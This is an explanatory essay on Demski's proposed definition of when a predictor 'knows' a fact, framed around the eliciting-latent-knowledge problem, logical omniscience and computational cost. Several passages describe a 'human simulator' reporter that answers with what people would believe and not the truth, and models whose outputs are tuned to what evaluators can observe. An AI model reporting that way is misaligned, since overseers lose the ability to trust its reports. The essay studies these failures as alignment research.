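# Computationally accessible knowledge: when a predictor counts as knowing a fact

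## The predictor, its execution trace and the missing definition of knowledge

Computationally accessible knowledge is a proposed account of when a computing system counts as knowing a fact that it never states. Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend), named and sketched the idea in 2022. He had in mind a predictor, a system judged only by how well it predicts observations, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's satellite pictures. Such a system may carry information about the world that its forecasts leave out, and the problem of getting it to report that information is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Demski's idea is an attempt to define that latent knowledge.

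### The vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of alignment. Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to run, so its owners train an AI system to run it. The core of that system is a predictor, which takes the vault's camera video so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch and score forecast videos, a second model learns to imitate the scores, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecast scores best.

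People score the predicted video, but they care about what happens in the room. Suppose one sequence of actions traps a thief at the door, while another lets the thief put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera and walk off with the real one. The two predicted videos may match pixel for pixel, in which case they get the same score and the search could pick either sequence. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might get round any set of sensors, and because they think it dangerous to keep adding sensors in a race against one's own AI system.

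They hope to find the missing information inside the predictor. To forecast the second video correctly, it had to work out that the picture would still show a diamond after the real one had left the building, and it is hard to see how it could do that without representing the photograph somewhere. As a concrete case, they assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor fixes the variables it has been given (the video so far and the actions), computes probabilities for all the others, and reads the forecast video off the result. If it forecasts a diamond because a thief will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear among those probabilities. In one version, the thief puts up a fake screen that rips long after the theft, and a predictor that forecasts the rip has to represent the screen throughout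 its calculation.

This argument works well for Bayes nets but is weaker for trained networks in general. A predictor might have learned only that certain sequences of actions go with pictures of diamonds. It would forecast the faked video just as well, and its computation might contain nothing that corresponds to a photograph. Christiano and colleagues accept that real models may use heuristics and correlations, but they argue that a method for eliciting knowledge should work however the predictor reasons. A method that fails when the predictor is a Bayes net therefore doesn't meet their requirement.

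We can look for a difference between the two futures in the predictor's execution trace, which is the full record of its computation on one input, including that input. For a neural network, the trace is a very long list of unlabeled numbers. Including the input is a choice, which Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) makes explicitly. Anyone who has the trace therefore also has everything the predictor observed, and could in principle ignore the rest of the trace and reason from the observations alone.

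Whether the diamond is still in the room is a latent variable, a fact about the world that the predicted observations do not show directly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and became observable for Johann Galle when he turned a telescope on it in September 1846. For ELK, they argue, the relevant observer is the person asking the questions. A variable can be latent for that person even if they have the same data as the model. In another of their examples, a drone streams its laser range measurements to a human operator, who receives every point but cannot interpret them, while the drone's own model infers the shapes of the objects around it. Friedl and colleagues set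 differences in computing power aside and assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world. An account of computationally accessible knowledge cannot make that assumption, because it is about how much computation it takes to reach a fact.

### Two kinds of reporter

A reporter is a system trained to answer questions by reading the predictor's computation. The obvious way to build one is to train it on situations people fully understand, such as a vault operated by a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are easy to spot, and hope it still answers honestly in situations people do not understand.

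Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both pass this training. The first, which they call the direct translator, maps the predictor's variables onto human concepts. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the direct translator can search those points for the diamond and convert its coordinates into an answer such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The second, the human simulator, takes only the video so far, the actions and the forecast video from the trace, and works out what a person who saw those would believe.

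The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to the training questions, because the trainers picked questions that people get right. When asked about the photograph, the direct translator answers that the diamond has gone, while the human simulator answers that it is on its pedestal, as any human viewer would think. Training does not reliably favour the direct translator. If the human labels contain systematic mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces those mistakes.

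Penalising long or slow reporters may not be enough to separate the human simulator from the direct translator. Such a penalty looks promising because the simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about everything, while the translator only needs a kind of dictionary. But as the predictor's network grows, the dictionary may become more complicated without any obvious limit, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. In a network of 10<sup>13</sup> variables, almost any question might require looking at a great many of them. Christiano and colleagues see more hope in penalising slowness than length, because the direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, but they do not claim that this works.

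*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the distinction to language models, whose outputs may be tuned to what an evaluator can observe while their internal features track something else. Friedl and colleagues formalise this worry by proving that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. They define an honest agent as one that accurately reports its beliefs, which presupposes some way of saying what its beliefs are.

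### Whether the problem needs a definition

ARC's problem statement also leaves "knows" undefined. The goal is a system that never gives an answer it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another, so the meaning of "knows" determines which omissions count as failures by the reporter.

Suppose that the vault's camera also picks up a sheet of paper covered in code, that the coded message names the thief's buyer, and that the predictor reproduces the marks correctly in its forecast. If the message is long enough, only one readable text fits the marks, so the name strictly follows from the information the predictor has. Hardly anyone would call a reporter dishonest for omitting the name, whereas omitting the photograph would seem dishonest. A usable standard of knowledge therefore has to include less than everything that follows from the predictor's trace, or every reporter would count as dishonest,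 but more than the forecast itself, or there would be no latent knowledge and no problem to solve.

Christiano and colleagues chose not to define knowledge. They offer some informal signs of it and leave the final verdict to human judgement. They think their research does not need a definition yet. In that research, one side proposes a training method, and the other looks for a case in which the method yields a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer although the predictor plainly "knew better". So far, they say, every method they have considered fails in cases where nobody would dispute that the predictor knew better. They expect the field to have made a good deal of progress by the time a method survives all the clear cases and people have to argue over what the AI really knew. They do not expect a formal definition until someone has solved the problem.

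Demski grants in *ELK Thought Dump* that defining knowledge is "a huge can of worms", but he thinks an actual solution may have to rest on a definition. He later told ARC, more hopefully, that in some cases a solution might follow fairly easily from a good definition, and that he wanted that kind of solution. One of the ELK report's authors agreed that this was a sound reason to look for a definition.

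The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they suit different purposes. One clear case is enough to refute a training method, and recognising it doesn't require a definition of knowledge. Showing that a reporter leaves out nothing the model knows requires a claim about every case, including the unclear ones, and it is hard to see how to state that claim without defining what counts as knowledge. The same problem affects arguments that ELK is impossible, which, as the ARC side observed in that exchange, tend to rely on situations where it is unclear whether the model knows anything. Friedl and colleagues note that philosophers have no agreed theory of knowledge, so they stipulate a representation of an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world. ARC has focused on other work, which Christiano describes in *returning to arc* (2026) as a search for mechanistic explanations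 of how neural networks behave, although the Alignment Research Center still refers readers to the 2021 report for the wider programme.

### Length, time and secret keys

Demski's criterion uses a few ideas from computer science. A program is a finite list of instructions, and its length is the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to write it down. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings, so there are about a million strings of 20 bits and about a trillion of 40. Length therefore measures how much someone must specify to pick out one program from the rest, or how long a blind search might take to find it.

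Running time is the number of steps a program takes. It varies so much that people often measure it by its base-2 logarithm, which counts doublings. On this scale, a million steps is about 20, a billion is about 30, and doubling the running time adds 1. A short program can take a long time to run. An instruction to count to 2<sup>100</sup> one step at a time fits on a line, but a machine performing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to carry it out. A telephone directory with a look-up routine is a much longer program, but it runs quickly.

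A problem is tractable if some program solves it in a realistic number of steps. Sorting a million names, for example, takes roughly twenty million comparisons, which a laptop can do easily. A problem is intractable if no known method solves it in a realistic number of steps, though for many such problems nobody has proved that a fast method cannot exist. Exact inference in a large Bayes net is a standard example. A hundred yes-or-no variables have 2<sup>100</sup> joint settings, and methods that avoid checking most of them work for some networks, but no one has found one that works for all. Christiano and colleagues therefore think it implausible that a reporter could do perfect inference about the real world. Their extreme case is an encrypted message, which they expect would be prohibitively hard for the AI to read.

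Encryption deliberately exploits intractability. The sender scrambles a message with a secret key, such as a random string of 128 bits, and a recipient who has the key can unscramble it almost at once. Someone without the key can try every possible key until readable text comes out, and no known attack on a well-designed cipher does much better. There are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> keys, so trying them all at a billion billion keys a second would take about ten million million years. The program for this search is short. A program that contains the right key is 128 bits longer and finishes immediately, so the extra 128 bits halve the running time about 128 times. Both programs eventually output the same message, but only the one with the key finishes soon enough to be useful.

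Demski similarly counts a predictor as knowing a fact when a computationally close variant of the predictor could report that fact. Such a variant is the predictor with a small modification that adds little computation.

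## From all consequences to those that can be computed

Demski's criterion narrows a much broader definition, which he calls probabilistic knowledge. Under that definition, the predictor knows whatever an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power and a good model of the world could infer from its execution trace. The reasoner's model includes how people trained the predictor and how activity inside it correlates with events outside it. Suppose a pattern of numbers appears in the trace almost only when a thief has taken the diamond. The ideal reasoner can infer the theft from the pattern, so the predictor counts as knowing about the theft even if it never uses the pattern.

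### Tracking the truth

Demski reaches this definition in *ELK Thought Dump* through the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held in 1981 that knowledge is belief that tracks the truth. On Nozick's account, as described in *Is Knowledge Safe?* (Baumann, 2008), a person knows that p when p is true, they believe p, they would not believe p if it were false, and they would believe p if it were true. Philosophers call the third condition "sensitivity" and the fourth "adherence". If someone glances at a stopped clock showing noon when it happens to be noon, their belief about the time is true. But they would still have believed it was noon if they had looked ten minutes later, so their belief is not sensitive and they do not know that it is noon.

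Nozick meant "would" counterfactually, so we check what the person believes in possible worlds close to ours where p is false. Demski thinks conditional probability suits the predictor better, and argues for this with the example of a row of dominoes.

The predictor sees someone push the first domino and knows that nothing will get in the way, so it knows that the last domino will fall. To check sensitivity, we suppose that the last domino does not fall. If we do this by causal intervention, we leave the past as it was and hold the last domino upright. The predictor has still seen the push, so it still expects the domino to fall. It therefore fails the sensitivity condition, and we would have to say that it doesn't know what the push leads to. Ernest Sosa had raised a similar difficulty for Nozick. In his example, a man drops a rubbish bag down the chute of his building and believes that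 it is now in the basement. He would believe this even if the bag had snagged on the way down, yet most people would say that he knows where it is.

With conditional probability, we instead weight all the situations in which the last domino stays up by their probability, and check what the predictor expects in them. Suppose someone pushes the first domino half the time, and one pushed row in a thousand gets stuck. The last domino then stays up in about 50 per cent of cases, and in almost all of those nobody pushed the first domino and the predictor expected no fall. Given that the last domino stays up, the probability that the predictor did not expect it to fall is about 0.999, so the predictor passes.

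Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, defends the same change on more general grounds. She requires that the probability of not believing p, given that p is false, and the probability of believing p, given that p is true, each exceed a threshold close to 1. How close depends on how bad that kind of error would be for whoever is judging the knowledge claim. One of her reasons is that closeness between possible worlds is a poor guide to which errors matter. Imagine that a cosmic ray vaporises the tree in front of you, takes its place, and looks exactly like a tree from where you stand. That world differs from ours less than one in which landscapers arrive with a truck and dig up the tree. Yet hardly anyone would say that the ray threatens your knowledge that there is a tree, and Roush thinks this is because the ray is so improbable.

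Conditional probability has a weakness, because it depends on how often things happen. If someone pushes the first domino 999 times out of 1,000, then the row got stuck in about half the cases in which the last domino stays up, and the predictor is wrong in all of those. Its sensitivity falls from 0.999 to about 0.5, though neither the predictor nor the dominoes have changed. Roush can deal with this because she also counts people as knowing a fact when they know other facts that imply it, and the push and the clear path together imply the fall. Demski adds no such clause, but he warns that a high correlation in training is not the same as a high correlation once the whole system is in use.

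He also simplifies the conditions to fit the problem. Nobody outside the vault can check whether p is true, and the reporter's purpose is to find out what the predictor believes. He therefore drops the truth and belief conditions and merges the other two into a single requirement that X and the reporter's statement that X be highly correlated. He regards this as necessary and sufficient for trusting the reporter.

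### Why counting too much is safe

Demski makes the definition precise by imagining a single probability distribution over both the predictor's full computation and a set of events people can understand, such as the diamond being in the room. He calls this distribution a third-person perspective because it does not depend on any one system's sensors. We translate a trace by conditioning the distribution on that trace and reading off the probabilities of the understandable events.

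Such a distribution would be hard to obtain. The predictor may divide up the world in ways that no human does, so the distribution has to include those ways and assign probabilities to facts about diamonds and rooms under each. Demski notes that this means solving a translation problem before the translating starts. In one version, he uses the probabilities that people would arrive at if they could reason perfectly about the trace. Any better reporter that they could come to trust after enough thought would already have influenced those probabilities. He admits that the proposal is a bit absurd, since it amounts to asking people to look at the predictor and see what they can figure out.

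Either version counts the predictor as knowing too much. If it knows how a huge, intricate layout of dominoes is set up, it counts as knowing exactly how they will fall, even if it never worked that out. It also counts as knowing the name of the thief's buyer, because the name follows from the coded message on the vault's camera.

Demski argues that this excess does no harm to safety. The danger in ELK comes from things that the predictor knows and people do not. If a definition covers everything the predictor knows and more, a reporter that reports everything the definition covers will include all of those things. The extra answers are true, or at least have the probability that the evidence supports, so hearing them leaves nobody worse off.

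Detecting every correlation between the trace and the world would take too much computation, because the reporter would have to simulate many possible worlds in detail. People want to run the reporter on a real vault, and nobody could build one that met this standard. That remains a problem even if an intractable solution still counts as a solution, as with exact inference in Bayes nets.

Demski considers giving the third-person perspective some uncertainty about logic and mathematics, so that it would not work out every consequence of the trace. It would need enough uncertainty to leave out what the predictor has not computed, without also leaving out what it has. He does not know how to specify that level of uncertainty, let alone how to build a distribution that has it.

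Truth-tracking does not help to set the level, because it cannot be applied to logical truths. Checking whether a belief is sensitive requires cases where the belief is false, and a logical truth is never false. Roush points out that conditional probability does not help, since we would be conditioning on something with probability zero. For knowledge of an implication, she looks instead at how a person's beliefs vary together. Someone who knows that q implies p will, with high probability, believe p if they believe q, and not believe q if they do not believe p. This condition describes how a person manages their beliefs rather than a correlation between a belief and the world.

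### Logical omniscience

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, had run into the same excess decades earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* traces the field's standard approach to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, which interpreted knowledge in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be. An agent knows a sentence when the sentence is true in every possible world that fits all the agent's information. A woman watching the rain from her window knows that it is raining, because her information rules out every world where it isn't.

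Such an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Suppose the agent knows A and B, and that A and B together entail C, meaning that C is true in every possible world where A and B are both true. Since the agent knows A and B, both are true in every world that fits its information. So C is also true in all of those worlds, and by the definition the agent knows C. The argument works for any number of premises. With none, it shows that the agent knows every logical truth, since a logical truth holds in all possible worlds.

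Philosophers call this result logical omniscience. Most of it also holds for probabilistic knowledge when the agent's information is the execution trace. If A entails C, then C is at least as probable as A, whatever the trace contains. A consequence of several uncertain premises can be less probable than any one of them. If each premise is 99 per cent probable, the probability of the consequence can be as low as 98 per cent with two premises and zero with a hundred. This loss comes from the uncertainty of the premises, not the difficulty of the reasoning. The marks of the coded message are in the trace for certain, so the buyer's name gets a probability close to 1 even if decrypting the message would take longer than the age of the universe.

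No real agent is like this. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, calls it absurd that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of basic assumptions about whole numbers, should know all of its theorems. Soysal (2023), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, gives a more everyday case. Ola knows that her school has 6,299 students. She can order the right amount of school gear and answer questions about the number, but she has no idea whether it is prime. (It is, though to find this out by hand she would have to try dividing it by each of the 22 primes up to 79.)

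Robert Stalnaker, whom Soysal quotes, understands knowledge as a capacity to make one's actions depend on a fact. Ola's orders depend on the number of students, since she would order more if there were more. But until she has done the divisions, nothing she does can depend on whether that number is prime. In a 1991 paper, Stalnaker argued that because our computing power is limited, we can have the capacity that comes with knowing one thing but lack the capacity that would come with knowing its consequences. He also remarked that computation would make no sense for someone who already had all the consequences.

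In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Schwarz similarly describes these cases as failures of access rather than ignorance. Suppose he makes a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. A friend could explain that the bishop can go to a certain square, that Schwarz then has only two replies, and that both lose. None of this would be news to him, because he already knew where the bishop could go and how the pieces move. He hadn't put the information together in the form he needed to choose a move.

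Schwarz uses the example against two common repairs. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones, so that an agent can leave open a situation that logic excludes. But Schwarz cannot say which impossible situation he had in mind when he thought his move was safe, though it surely was not one in which the bishop can't move. Other philosophers divide the mind into fragments and suppose that people do not combine information across them. Schwarz finds this more promising, but he objects that people often manage to combine two or three facts and fail with seven or eight. He thinks we need a model of how agents store information and retrieve it in the format they need, and he is not sure there is a simple one.

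### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed a computational model of knowledge in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994). They worked on distributed systems, in which many processors exchange messages, and had found possible-worlds knowledge useful for analysing them. They call this implicit knowledge, and a designer can ascribe it to a processor from outside whether or not the processor could ever compute it. But a processor that has to act on its knowledge must be able to compute it, so they included the means of computing it in their definition.

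The algorithmic knowledge model divides an agent's state into an algorithm and some data. The algorithm takes a sentence and the data, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". "Yes" means the agent knows the sentence. "No" means the agent doesn't know it, not that the sentence is false. "?" means the agent cannot work out whether it knows. An agent has algorithmic knowledge of a sentence exactly when its algorithm returns "Yes" for that sentence and the agent's current data.

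Suppose two agents receive the same encrypted message and only one has the key. The agent with the key has an efficient algorithm for decrypting the message, so it has algorithmic knowledge of the contents. The other agent's algorithm returns "?". Both have implicit knowledge of the contents, because the encrypted text contains all the information, but that knowledge has no practical use for the agent without the key. Halpern and colleagues let whoever is building the model decide whether to treat the key as part of the data or part of the algorithm.

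In another of their examples, a processor lacks algorithmic knowledge of a fact that would be easy to infer. Processor A keeps sending a message to processor B until B acknowledges it. Before the acknowledgement arrives, a third processor may send A something that it could only have sent if B already had the message. A then has enough information to infer that B has received it, but A's program only checks for acknowledgements, so A goes on sending. An extra line of code would have let A make the inference.

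Halpern and colleagues require that the agent already have a particular algorithm in its state when a question is asked. Otherwise, an agent would count as knowing the answer whenever it was able to run some program that gives it. Suppose one program always answers "Yes" and another always answers "No". For any question about what the agent knows, one of them gives the right answer, and the agent can run both, but it still doesn't have the answer unless it knows which program to use.

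Algorithmic knowledge avoids logical omniscience completely, but this invites the opposite objection, that it requires too little of an agent. If any algorithm is allowed, an agent may know "A and B" without knowing A, or without knowing "B and A". Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that without constraints on the algorithms, algorithmic knowledge has no interesting properties of its own. The definition also does not ensure truth, since an algorithm can return "Yes" for a false sentence, and they accept that it strictly defines a kind of belief.

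Restricting the algorithm recovers some laws. An algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only when the agent has implicit knowledge of the sentence and "No" only when the agent lacks it. Algorithmic knowledge based on a sound algorithm is always true. But soundness alone is a weak requirement, because an algorithm that always returns "?" meets it. If the algorithm is also complete, meaning that it never returns "?", algorithmic knowledge coincides with implicit knowledge and the agent is logically omniscient again.

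Useful algorithms lie between those extremes. Halpern and colleagues describe one for a database that stores statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Nobody knows a fast way to decide in general whether a query follows from the stored statements. Hector Levesque devised a test that runs fast on statements in a standard form and never accepts a query that doesn't follow, though it misses some that do. A database that returns "Yes" when a query passes this test, and "?" otherwise, has knowledge with some definite structure. The objection about missing laws is therefore right about the bare definition, but it is mainly a reason to specify the algorithm.

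### What Soysal means by "easily"

Soysal also objects that the 1994 definition places no firm limit on time. An agent counts as knowing a sentence if its algorithm eventually returns "Yes". But a baseball outfielder who would need three hours to calculate where the ball will land doesn't know where it will land in any sense that helps with catching it. Halpern and colleagues do require the algorithm to finish within one round of the system's activity, but the modeller decides how long a round is. Ho Ngoc Duc, whose work Soysal builds on, put time into the formulas in 2001. He wrote K<sup>n</sup>φ to mean that the agent, if asked about φ, can reliably derive the answer "yes" within n units of time. That gives a different notion of knowledge for every n, while we ordinarily seem to have only one.

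Soysal returns to a single notion by adding a time threshold. On her model, an agent believes φ if and only if its algorithm would return "Yes" to φ within ε units of time, where ε is roughly a few seconds. The agent knows φ if the answer is also correct. Ola knows that 38,624 is not prime, although she has never thought about that number, because she can see at once that it is even. If she would need three weeks of thought to conclude that 38,629 is prime, she does not yet believe it.

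The threshold varies with the situation in which someone ascribes the belief. Soysal follows Stalnaker, who saw a continuum between information that is easy to get at and information that is not, and thought that people draw the line somewhat arbitrarily in different places on different occasions. In a timed quiz, a contestant may count as knowing only what they can produce in a split second. For simplicity, Soysal considers only time, not memory or other resources. A few seconds is a natural scale for people, since they have roughly that long to answer a question or catch a ball. A program has no such scale, and the same program may run ten times faster on a different machine.

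Soysal's agents can know a lot of logic without knowing all of it, because the limit applies to the total time. Suppose that the limit is three seconds, and that Ola needs two seconds to confirm A, two to confirm B, and another half second to put them together. She knows A and she knows B, but she does not yet know "A and B", because that takes her four and a half seconds. So an agent on this model can fail to know even a trivial consequence of what it knows, meaning one that follows by one standard rule of inference. Requiring a competent agent to know all such consequences would bring back logical omniscience, because a long proof is a chain of these steps. An agent that knew the premises would know the result of the first step, therefore the result of the second, and so on to the end.

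Soysal combines this with impossible worlds to keep the old idea that an agent knows what is true in all the worlds compatible with its information. On her model, a world is compatible if it contains everything the agent can easily and correctly compute to be true, and nothing the agent can easily and correctly compute not to be true. This may not satisfy Schwarz, who wanted to know what the chess player's impossible situation is like, but in Soysal's model the algorithm and its time limit explain why the player misses the checkmate, and the worlds only represent the result.

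Soysal's condition that the answer be correct is weak. A program that immediately answers "Yes" to everything would count as knowing every truth, because its answer is correct whenever the sentence is true. She presents correctness as a minimum and suggests that one could also require, for instance, that the algorithm not return "Yes" in the nearest worlds where the sentence is false. This is Nozick's sensitivity condition, applied to an algorithm that must also be fast.

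### Beliefs nobody has thought about yet

Soysal's model implies that people hold many beliefs they have never thought about. Philosophers call such beliefs tacit, and they disagree about whether someone already holds a belief that they would form immediately if asked.

Bjerring and Skipper, whose 2019 model is the main rival to Soysal's, describe someone who believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining then the streets are wet. This person can immediately answer "yes" when asked whether the streets are wet. On Bjerring and Skipper's model, a short piece of reasoning would lead the person to believe that the streets are wet. Soysal thinks the person believed it all along. In her view, beliefs explain people's readiness to act, and this belief explains why the person can answer immediately.

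But the two beliefs the person clearly has, plus one easy inference, explain the quick answer just as well. Being ready to form a belief also seems different from having it. If a friend asked someone reading in a quiet room whether music was playing, they would say no at once, but perhaps only because the question made them listen. Soysal's argument is stronger when the answer already affects what the person does. If the person puts on boots before going out, it is natural to say they believe the streets are wet, even if they have not put the thought into words.

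Soysal also objects that Bjerring and Skipper measure triviality by the length of a derivation. A short derivation may be hard to find, because at each step there are many rules to try and many beliefs to try them on, while a result with a long derivation may be easy to produce because the person remembers it. So the existence of a short derivation does not mean that the person can reach the conclusion. This objection seems right whichever side one takes in the dispute about tacit belief.

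The dispute matters less for a reporter than for a theory of the mind, because both sides rely on the possibility of asking. A truthful person who was asked whether the streets were wet would have said that they were, whether they already believed it or came to believe it only on being asked.

### A predictor that nobody can ask

The SmartVault's predictor only forecasts video. It can't take the question "Is the diamond in the room?" as input or return "Yes" as output. If the algorithm in Halpern and colleagues' definition is the one the predictor runs, then the predictor has no algorithmic knowledge of anything, including the photograph in front of the camera. If someone else supplies an algorithm for answering questions, they need a reason for choosing it, because even a program that always answers "Yes" is right about the photograph whenever there is one. Halpern and colleagues ruled out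 such programs by requiring the algorithm to be part of the agent's own state, but the predictor's state contains no algorithm for answering questions.

Soysal wants knowledge to extend to agents that cannot talk. Stalnaker mentions a shrewd but inarticulate chess player who can use information to choose a move but not to answer a question, so Soysal lets "Yes" stand for any behaviour that would tend to satisfy the agent's desires if the sentence were true. The predictor's only behaviour is its forecasts, and the closest thing it has to a desire is for them to be accurate. When the photograph matches the diamond pixel for pixel, the same forecast is accurate whether or not the diamond is there, so the forecast cannot show that the predictor knows the difference. If the thief uses a screen that will later rip, the forecast does depend on the screen, but people will then see the rip in the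 forecast for themselves. On this broader version, the predictor counts as knowing mainly facts that show up on camera, and hardly any latent ones.

The processor that waits for an acknowledgement is in a similar position. It has evidence that the other processor has the message, and although its own program never draws that conclusion, a slightly different program would. To count this as knowledge, we also have to consider programs close to the one the agent runs. Halpern and colleagues' use of the agent's state ensured that the agent itself had the means of answering. We lose that safeguard when we consider other programs, so we have to limit how far they may differ from the agent's own.

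## The criterion: a close variant could report the fact

In a proposal published on 30 March 2022, Demski defines a system as knowing something when a computationally close version of the system could report it. The predictor doesn't need its own way of answering questions, but it doesn't know facts that follow from its execution trace only through an unrealistically long calculation. Demski draws the line there because he thinks information counts as knowledge only if the system could feasibly use it to do something.

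### Two copies of a book

Suppose you own a book that explains SuperSort, an imaginary algorithm that sorts lists faster than any real one. A friend asks you to speed up a program that does a lot of sorting. You look up SuperSort, write it into the program and check whether the program runs faster. Demski thinks that, in a pragmatic sense, you know how to write SuperSort. If the book is encrypted and you don't have the key, you have to try something else, and Demski concludes that you don't have the knowledge in that sense.

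An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could read either copy, so probabilistic knowledge treats them alike. Demski's criterion distinguishes them by how much work it takes to turn each copy into a working program.

Demski's sense of "know" is closer to having something at one's disposal, so people count as knowing whatever is in the books they own. In ordinary usage, we would hesitate to say that a lawyer with a full set of unread statutes knows the law. But Demski's sense suits the vault, since people want to hear about the photograph in front of the camera whether or not the predictor ever used that part of its trace. If the book were somewhere in an uncatalogued library of ten million volumes, though, you could hardly use it, even though every page is readable. A measure of closeness therefore has to include how hard it is to specify where to look.

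### L-knowledge

Demski gives a provisional formal version called L-knowledge, where L is a number chosen in advance. It concerns a latent variable X with two possible values, such as whether the diamond is in the room. An extractor here is a program that reads the predictor's execution trace in a given situation and outputs two bits. The first bit indicates whether the extractor can determine X in that situation. If it can, the second bit gives the value of X.

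Let K be the length of the program in bits, and T the number of steps it takes to run. The predictor has L-knowledge of X in a situation when some program outputs a first bit of "true" in that situation and satisfies

K + log<sub>2</sub> T < L.

The program has to be right about X in every situation where its first bit is true, not just the one we are asking about.

Both parts of the sum are necessary, because a very short program could try every possibility if it had unlimited time, and a program of unlimited length could contain a table that lists the answer for every possible trace. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes a table of this kind that contains a suitable reply to every possible conversation up to some generous length. The table is finite, so a computer could in principle pass for a person by looking up its replies, but the table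 would not fit inside the observable universe.

Suppose, for example, that the vault predictor's trace is a list of 2<sup>30</sup> (about a billion) numbers. One entry is 1 if the predictor has computed that the diamond will be in the room, 2 if it has computed that the diamond will be gone, and 0 if it has computed neither. The entry might be 0 on a night when the lights are off and the forecast is black whatever happens to the diamond. An extractor reads this entry and answers "in the room" for 1, answers "gone" for 2 and abstains for 0.

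Suppose the program's instructions take 120 bits. Specifying one entry out of 2<sup>30</sup> takes 30 more bits, so K is 150. If the program runs for about a thousand steps, log<sub>2</sub> T is about 10, and the sum of K and log<sub>2</sub> T is about 160. With L set at 200, the predictor has L-knowledge of the theft on the night of the photograph, when the entry is 2.

Now suppose no entry contains the answer, but the trace includes the coordinates of the diamond and the walls. A program that calculates the answer from these might need 40 more bits of instructions and a million steps. The sum is 190 + 20 = 210, so this program doesn't establish L-knowledge when L is 200, though it would if L were 220. Making the program a thousand times slower would add only 10 to the sum.

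One program that works is enough to establish L-knowledge, but showing that L-knowledge is absent requires ruling out every program short enough to qualify. The first extractor abstains on the dark night, but there are about 2<sup>200</sup> other qualifying programs, and one of them might find evidence about the diamond elsewhere in the trace.

### Why the program may abstain

If the program could not abstain, it would have to give the right answer in every situation. On some nights the trace may contain no information about the diamond. One such night would disqualify every program, so the predictor would not count as knowing about the diamond on any other night.

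Requiring only that the program be right in the situation we are asking about would be no better. Programs that always give the same answer, which Halpern and colleagues also had to rule out, would then qualify. On any given night one of them is right, and it takes perhaps ten bits and a few steps, so the predictor would have L-knowledge of everything even for a very low L. Demski's definition excludes these programs because they answer every night and are sometimes wrong.

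Demski points out that a version of the trick still works. A program could recognise one particular night, give the right answer then and abstain on all others. It would never be wrong, but it would have to contain enough information to pick out that night. If that takes 250 bits, the program doesn't qualify when L is 200. But if L is high enough to allow programs that pick out single situations, everything counts as known.

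L-knowledge is also strict about errors, so an extractor that is right 95 per cent of the time when it answers doesn't qualify. Demski mentions a relaxed version that would require only some percentage of correct answers, but he doesn't develop it. He is also less confident that L-knowledge is a safe overestimate of what the predictor knows than he is about probabilistic knowledge. Probabilistic knowledge seems to cover everything the predictor knows, but he thinks L-knowledge may miss some real knowledge.

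### Families of questions

The definition is uninformative for a fixed mathematical fact. The number 6,299 is prime in every situation, so a program that always answers "prime" is never wrong, and every predictor needs only a few bits to have L-knowledge that 6,299 is prime. To learn something about a predictor, we have to ask about something that varies from one trace to another, such as whether the number in a particular entry is prime.

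Aaronson arrives at much the same requirement from the problem of logical omniscience. In an example he takes from Stalnaker, most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but struggle if asked for the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson suggests describing what someone knows by the infinite families of questions they can answer quickly. Checking multiplications and finding factors are different families, and a person can have a fast method for the first but not for the second.

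He raises the difficulty that one question may belong to several families. Deciding whether a large number is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers) is hard for people in general but easy when the number ends in 0. He concludes that a person knows 432,150 is composite if they have a fast method for some family that includes the question and recognise that the question belongs to it. In L-knowledge, the first bit can represent this recognition. An extractor can check the last digit, answer "composite" if it is 0 and the number is larger than 10, and abstain otherwise.

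### Implications sorted by cost

Each case below concerns whatever number, message or state the trace contains. The third column gives rough values of log<sub>2</sub> T on an ordinary computer, assuming that the program doesn't have to search for the relevant part of the trace. A machine running a billion steps a second completes about 2<sup>46</sup> steps in a day.

| In the trace | What we ask for | log<sub>2</sub> T | Does the verdict rest on an unproved assumption? |
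|---|---|---|---|
| A value in plain form | That value | 10 | No |
| A 2,048-bit product of two primes, and one of them | The other prime | 20 | No |
| A 2,048-bit number | Whether it is prime | 34 for a quick test, more for an exact one | No |
| A 2,048-bit product of two large primes | Both primes | 107 to 112 | Yes, that no much faster method exists |
| An encrypted message and its 128-bit key | The message | 20 | No |
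| The encrypted message without the key | The message | 128 or more | Yes, that the cipher has no serious weakness |
| The state of a simulation | The state 1,000 steps later | 20 | No |
| The state of a simulation | The state 10<sup>30</sup> steps later | 110 if the program runs every step | Depends on the simulation |

The table leaves out program length. A good factoring program is much longer than a routine for looking up a number, which makes the factors even less accessible under Demski's formula.

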